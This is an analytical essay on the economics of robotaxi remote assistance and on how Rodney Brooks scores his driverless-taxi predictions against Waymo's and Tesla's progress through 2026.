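Soon after the Cruise disclosure, DSHR's Blog (2023), a technology blog, roughly estimated that a robotaxi that needed no staff would come out about $54 a day ahead of a car with an Uber driver. With 1.5 workers per car at an Uber driver's pay, it would come out $162 behind. The difference implies that each worker costs about $144 a day. If one remote assistant covers 15 to 20 cars, as Cruise said, the assistant costs $7 to $10 a day per car, and the robotaxi stays more than $40 ahead.

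Templeton, who had also defended Waymo's use of remote staff in 2020, reached a similar conclusion on his blog. In *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?*, he wrote that a few requests for help an hour do not hurt commercial viability. Vogt went further and said there was little to gain by reducing the requests. He expected a larger fleet to need fewer assistants per car, because a small fleet has to keep extra people on duty for bursts of requests.

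Waymo's later figures support him. The company described its remote help, which it called fleet response, in May 2024, but it gave no numbers until two years after the Cruise disclosure, under pressure from Markey. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one for every 43 cars, compared with Cruise's one for every 15 to 20. The number of cars on the road per assistant is somewhat lower, because some of the 3,000 are always parked or charging.

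The cost per ride is a better measure, since it doesn't depend on how many cars are parked. Keeping seventy assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so each ride took less than two minutes of an assistant's time on average. Even at $30 an hour, the assistants would cost under 90 cents a ride. Waymo probably pays less on average, because about half of them work in the Philippines. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Waymo's chief safety officer had disclosed at a Senate hearing that some were there.

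So remote assistants cost far less than a robotaxi company saves by removing the driver. Brooks has a better case if he also counts the other support workers. An Uber driver cleans the car, refuels it and shuts the doors, while a robotaxi company has to pay other people to do this. Waymo told Markey that the assistants were a relatively small portion of the staff supporting its fleet, but it did not say how many people it employed in total. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how much Waymo saves by removing the driver.

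### How often Waymo's cars ask

Brooks has given two figures for how often people help a Waymo. In January 2025 he wrote that, according to "the reports", it happened every one to two miles. A year later he wrote that "it is believed to be every few miles". He named no source for either figure and didn't explain the change.

Cruise's 2023 figure is the only rate of help requests that a robotaxi company has published, and it does not settle the dispute. Markey asked all seven companies how often their cars requested help, and all refused to say. Waymo replied that the raw number was not material to understanding how well its system performed. It said that the rate per mile had fallen substantially and that its cars resolved the vast majority of requests before an agent answered.

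Waymo's staffing does not rule out even the higher of Brooks's rates, one request every one to two miles. Its cars were driving about four million miles a week in February 2026, so that rate would mean two to four million requests a week, with 11 to 21 seconds of an assistant's time for each. That would be enough if, as Waymo says, most requests resolve without help and the rest usually take seconds. The same staff could handle one request every five miles and spend nearly a minute on each, so the number of assistants is weak evidence of the rate.

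### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo had designed its cars to do this, but they sometimes sent a request for human confirmation before crossing. By nightfall, stationary Waymos were blocking many busy intersections.

Waymo said three days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that a spike in requests for confirmation had created a backlog, which delayed some answers and added to the congestion. The company paused its service and told the cars to pull over. It did not publish the number of requests.

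This is the best evidence that an average staffing ratio can mislead. Brooks guessed that 1,000 cars were on the road. If they had all requested help at once, and Waymo had 70 assistants on duty, the number it reported two months later, each assistant would have had about 14 requests. At half a minute per request, the last car would have waited about seven minutes, and it might have needed help again at the next traffic light without power.

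Brooks compared the confirmation request to a debugging feature that Waymo should have made unnecessary before it deployed so many cars. Waymo said it had introduced the requests out of caution in its early days, and that it would now give cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. If this works, the cars can do without some of the requests, which weakens the economic argument but also means that fewer people will check what the cars are about to do.

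Some problems need a person at the car. Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs, such as closing a door that a passenger has left open, which they find through an app called Honk. Tow-truck operators use the same app to find cars with more serious faults. In his mid-2026 post, Brooks counted the gig workers, customer-service agents and remote assistants as three crews who "intervene with the cars while they are driving". That isn't a fair description of someone who closes a door, since the car cannot leave until the door is shut. On the estimate above, one $20 call costs as much as remote assistance for more than twenty rides. Waymo has not said how many of these calls it makes.

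Brooks also worried about costs that Waymo does not pay. After the power cut, Waymo promised to expand its training for police and firefighters, having already trained more than 25,000 of them. Brooks saw this as making them responsible for what the cars cannot do. He asked what would happen in an earthquake, when the phone network might fail, the gig workers might have to look after themselves, and the firefighters would have more urgent work than moving robotaxis. He also wondered whether cities would tax the companies to pay for extra emergency workers, and whether the business could survive the tax.

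## Waymo and Tesla in the scorecards of 2025 and 2026

In 2018 Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off before 2032, even in a restricted area. Of all his dates, this one depends most on whether a car with remote helpers counts as driverless. By the end of 2024 Cruise was no longer operating, but Waymo was running taxis in parts of San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and had given four million rides that year. In his January 2025 scorecard, Brooks wrote that the San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted.

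Brooks's rules require him to colour a date red when the event arrives early, but he did not do so here. His reasons were that there were "humans in the loop" and that Waymo was less flexible than a human driver about where it stopped.

### Hemming and hawing

Brooks added the verdict "hemming and hawing" for cases like this, where something seems to have happened but falls short of what companies promised. In his mid-2026 post, he gave driverless taxis and flying cars as his two examples, and wrote of such cases, "I do want to claim accuracy".

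His prediction describes a service, but the new verdict depends on whether that service matches what the industry promised. This is a natural question for him, since he made his predictions in reply to executives who promised cars that would need no human help. But the verdict applies to events that seem to have happened early, so it can save one of his "no earlier than" (NET) dates from being wrong but can never make one wrong.

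When Brooks introduced the verdict in January 2025, he also wrote that companies "never disclose" the humans in the loop. This claim doesn't fit Waymo well, and elsewhere in the same scorecard he wrote that the companies "do acknowledge" their remote staff, though not very loudly.

Brooks seems to regard the matter as closed. In mid-2026 he counted six open dates between 2031 and 2045 in his table about cars. The table has seven, including NET 2032.

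### Critics and defenders

Several readers complained that Brooks was changing the rules in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a thread on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. A commenter called sashank_1509 argued that the standard was so vague that Brooks could keep claiming to be right until Waymo cut its cars off from the internet. Another, coderintherye, accused him of moving the goalposts and preferred prediction markets, which fix the conditions for a win in advance. The complaint is fair, because Brooks writes, interprets and marks the predictions himself, and he has not named a rate of remote help low enough to count as driverless.

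Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, went further and called the criticisms of Waymo "absurd to the point of dishonesty". One of them was Brooks's complaint that Waymos honked at each other in their car park at night. Gwern also claimed that Brooks did his best to talk about Tesla instead of Waymo, which is wrong, because the scorecard has far more about Waymo. Not all the faults were trivial. Brooks had seen a workman jump in front of a Waymo that was ignoring his stop sign, and he described men following Waymos with women inside, knowing that the women would have to get out on the street. But Gwern had a point, because none of these incidents affects whether Waymo had launched the service described in the prediction. They show that Waymo was worse than a good human driver in some ways, but the prediction did not require it to be better.

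Another critic, the commenter bhelkey, accused Brooks of "pretty heavy handed rules lawyering" in *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a thread that calvinfo started in January 2026. As evidence, bhelkey cited California reports for 2024, in which Waymo drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement and Zoox about 28,000.

Those figures don't measure remote help. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) defines a disengagement as a safety driver taking control because of a technology failure or another concern. Companies did not have to report disengagements for services under deployment permits, which Waymo needs to charge for driverless rides. The legal definition also covers cars with nobody inside, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), but only when safety requires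 switching the self-driving system off. A car that gets advice from someone remote and drives on has not disengaged. California abolished disengagement reports in April 2026. Companies must now report cars that stop in traffic and stay there until someone retrieves or drives them, but this requirement doesn't cover remote advice either.

Another commenter, strange_quark, pointed out the mistake about disengagements. The critic accepted the correction and added that a car needing help every 10 to 20 minutes would not be Level 4. SAE's standard sets no such limit, but the critic's test is a reasonable one for what most people mean by driverless.

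Newer data suggest that Waymo passes it. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported figures from California's Public Utilities Commission. From July to September 2026, Waymo's cars made 161,824 stops in which remote staff helped them, or about one every 200 miles, which is more than ten hours of driving at city speeds. The average ride was 4.25 miles, so if stops were equally likely on every mile, about one ride in 50 would have included one.

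The figure counts stops, so it probably leaves out help a car receives while moving. It therefore doesn't refute Brooks's estimates of one intervention every mile or two, or every few miles. It does show that passengers rarely have to wait for a remote human.

Brooks also had defenders. Strange_quark thought the companies were the ones lawyering, because they kept the frequency of remote help secret. Tao of Mac (2025), a technology blog, called the January 2025 scorecard "a refreshing dose of reality". A year earlier, Michael Hiltzik of the Los Angeles Times had presented Brooks as the person to put the industry's promises in perspective. Hiltzik suggested that sceptics must have felt vindicated when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. The authorities had done this to Cruise, but Waymo kept operating and gave its four million rides in the year after the column appeared.

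The favourable reading works well for the executives' forecasts, which Brooks was right to disbelieve, but less well for his NET 2032 prediction, because he chose the service and the date himself.

### Ten cities and fifty

In his mid-2026 post, Brooks relaxed the terms of a different prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He wrote that he had meant "really driverless" but would now count services with remote operators "since the world has changed out from under me". He would not count services with a safety driver in either front seat.

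He then scored the prediction as correct eighteen months early. Waymo was in five cities at the end of 2025: San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It had promised to add Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in 2026, which would make ten, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. He also noted a retreat by Waymo, which had stopped driving on freeways on 19 May 2026 after a number of safety incidents.

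Waymo has grown faster than that. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Denver matters because Brooks had noted in January that Waymo had made no promises about cities with heavy snow.

The fleet has roughly doubled in a year. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks quoted a website's estimates for August 2025, and Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, passed on Bloomberg's estimates for September 2026:

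| City | Cars, August 2025 | Cars, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 800 | over 1,200 |
| Los Angeles | 500 | over 900 |
| Phoenix | 400 | over 500 |
| Austin | 100 | over 300 |
| Atlanta | 36 | over 200 |
| Cities added in 2026 | none | over 500 |

After a short pause, Waymo began using freeways again at the end of July. Hubbard calculated that its weekly rides in California fell from about 315,000 in June to about 288,000 in July and August, then rose to about 357,000 in September. Despite the summer drop, Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in California between July and September, slightly more than it had given in all its cities in 2024.

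Much of Waymo's growth since the summer has been within cities it had already entered. In Dallas, it accepted only people from a waiting list until 4 August, when it opened to everyone with the app (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). It did the same in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa in October. Later that month it began adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five markets, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

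Brooks's date still holds, although Waymo would have to grow about three and a half times rather than five to reach 50 cities by the end of 2027. It would have to go from 14 cities to 50 in one year, adding 36, after adding nine in the first eight months of 2026. Counting by city limits adds Chandler and San Jose, which are both among the 100 biggest cities and are covered by Waymo's Phoenix and San Francisco services, but Waymo would still be more than 30 short.

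He was also right that driverless taxis would not reach ten major cities before 2025. Waymo had three at the start of that year and passed ten during 2026, so his date was also close. But Waymo skipped the marked stops that Brooks expected the services in these ten cities to use. He had allowed seven more years before any service let passengers choose where to stop.

### The relaxed rule and the 2032 date

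Brooks relaxed the rule for the 50-city prediction, which comes out right either way. But that prediction and NET 2032 are both about driverless taxi services, so if remote helpers don't disqualify Waymo from one, they shouldn't disqualify it from the other. The 2032 date would then be wrong by eight years, unless his complaint about stopping places is enough to disqualify Waymo.

Brooks has consistently complained that Waymo doesn't reliably drop him at his door. In 2024 it sometimes let him out half a block from his house in the rain, although he knew that it could always pull in right in front. He took two dozen more rides in 2025 and reported that the car rarely took him to his door and didn't warn him when it would stop elsewhere. In August 2026 he wrote that Waymo had promised in its app to take him home the previous night, but the car left him elsewhere, even after he had spent more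 than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

Brooks's original wording gives him some support. Beside the prediction, he noted that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already make arbitrary stops, and an Uber driver will usually stop where the passenger points. But the 2018 table contrasted arbitrary stops with reserved places like bus stops, and Waymo's service is much closer to Uber's than to that. Other passengers may also have less trouble than Brooks, whose house is on a very steep street where two cars can rarely pass each other.

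Half a block is inconvenient, but it's a small shortfall compared with eight years. If remote help is allowed, Waymo's San Francisco service fits the prediction well enough that the date should be red.

Brooks could defend his date better with the business test, but he has not done so here. His 2018 post required the service to be a sustainable business, and by that standard the date isn't wrong yet. It will be wrong if Waymo's San Francisco service covers its costs before 2032. In January 2025 he asked whether Waymo could expand fast enough within two years, and do it "in sight of profitability". He thought it had probably spent far more than $10 billion over 15 years, and a year later he put its revenue at about $350 million a year.

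### Tesla's taxis

Brooks's ten-city prediction also said that the same cars would run with human drivers at other times. Waymo has not fulfilled this part. Tesla was the company most likely to do so, having sold its software partly on the idea that owners' cars would double as taxis, which had "suckered" Brooks. But by January 2025 Musk had unveiled the Cybercab, a vehicle built specifically for the taxi service, and Brooks now considered dual use unlikely before 2050.

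Tesla presented its Cybercabs on a Hollywood studio lot in October 2024. Brooks wrote that people were remotely operating both the cars and the humanoid robots at the event. Press reports supported his claim about the robots, but his claim about the cars is much less certain. He also quoted Musk's expectation that Teslas would drive without supervision in Texas and California in 2025. By Brooks's count, Musk had now promised this for the following year eleven years in a row.

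In 2025 Tesla started a taxi service in Austin, with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. It began with 30 cars, and Tesla had reported at least seven accidents by October. In October Musk said the fleet would grow to 500 by the end of the year, and in November he said it would double, which Brooks took to mean 60 cars. Musk had also wanted the service to be in six more metropolitan areas by the end of the year, including Houston and Dallas. In mid-December there were confusing reports of Teslas driving in Austin with nobody inside, but the cars that carried paying customers still had monitors, and Brooks called the service "a facade".

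In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla's taxis all had human drivers "sitting in them or driving right behind in a chase car". The mention of chase cars suggests that some of the taxis were by then running without a driver inside. Read strictly, his relaxed rule would allow these taxis, since it excludes only people in the front seats. It still makes sense to exclude them, because a service that pays someone to follow each taxi saves no labour.

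It is unclear whether his description still holds. By late October 2026 Tesla's robotaxi zone in Houston covered roughly 250 square miles, about five times the area Bloomberg had estimated for Waymo there in September, though a large zone can have very few cars. Lambert noted that Waymo was expanding in cities where it already ran with nobody in the driver's seat, but did not say whether Tesla's Houston cars had anyone on board. Either way, this does not affect the 50-city prediction, because Waymo already serves both Houston and Austin.

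### The forecast for 2035

Brooks forecast in 2025 that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox would matter in the US over the ten years to the end of 2035. He added that the key measure would be how often humans intervene, because that would decide profitability.

Brooks's argument for the two companies is mostly about money. GM, Alphabet and Amazon backed the only three US companies that had deployed taxis without a crew, and GM had given up. If Waymo or Zoox also failed, or its growth slowed, he thought investors would be very unlikely to pay for another attempt. This is plausible for start-ups, but Tesla is a large company with its own car factories. To rule Tesla out, Brooks has to rely on his low opinion of its technology and its chances with regulators, and on his suspicion that humanoid robots will distract Musk.

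Zoox has not yet justified its inclusion in the forecast. In January 2026 its vehicles, which have no steering wheel or pedals, gave free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco to people who had applied to the company. Brooks judged Zoox about two years behind Waymo. By mid-2026 it covered more of San Francisco, but he wrote that it was "still not really available to the public".

The claim about intervention rates also looks doubtful. Waymo's remote assistants probably cost it less than a dollar a ride. A commenter in the 2026 thread guessed that vehicles and maintenance both cost more than human intervention, and estimated that each of Waymo's Jaguars cost over $150,000. A high intervention rate could still hold Waymo back if it made cities unwilling to accept the cars, as the traffic jams during the San Francisco power cut suggest.

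For now, empty driving may be a bigger problem. Hubbard reported that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard between July and September 2026, up from 41.1% in the previous three months. Waymo drove about 8.2 miles per ride, roughly a fifth more than before. Remote-assistance stops per mile did not change. Some of the empty driving may be temporary, because Waymo was adding cars during a slow summer and preparing to enter new areas.
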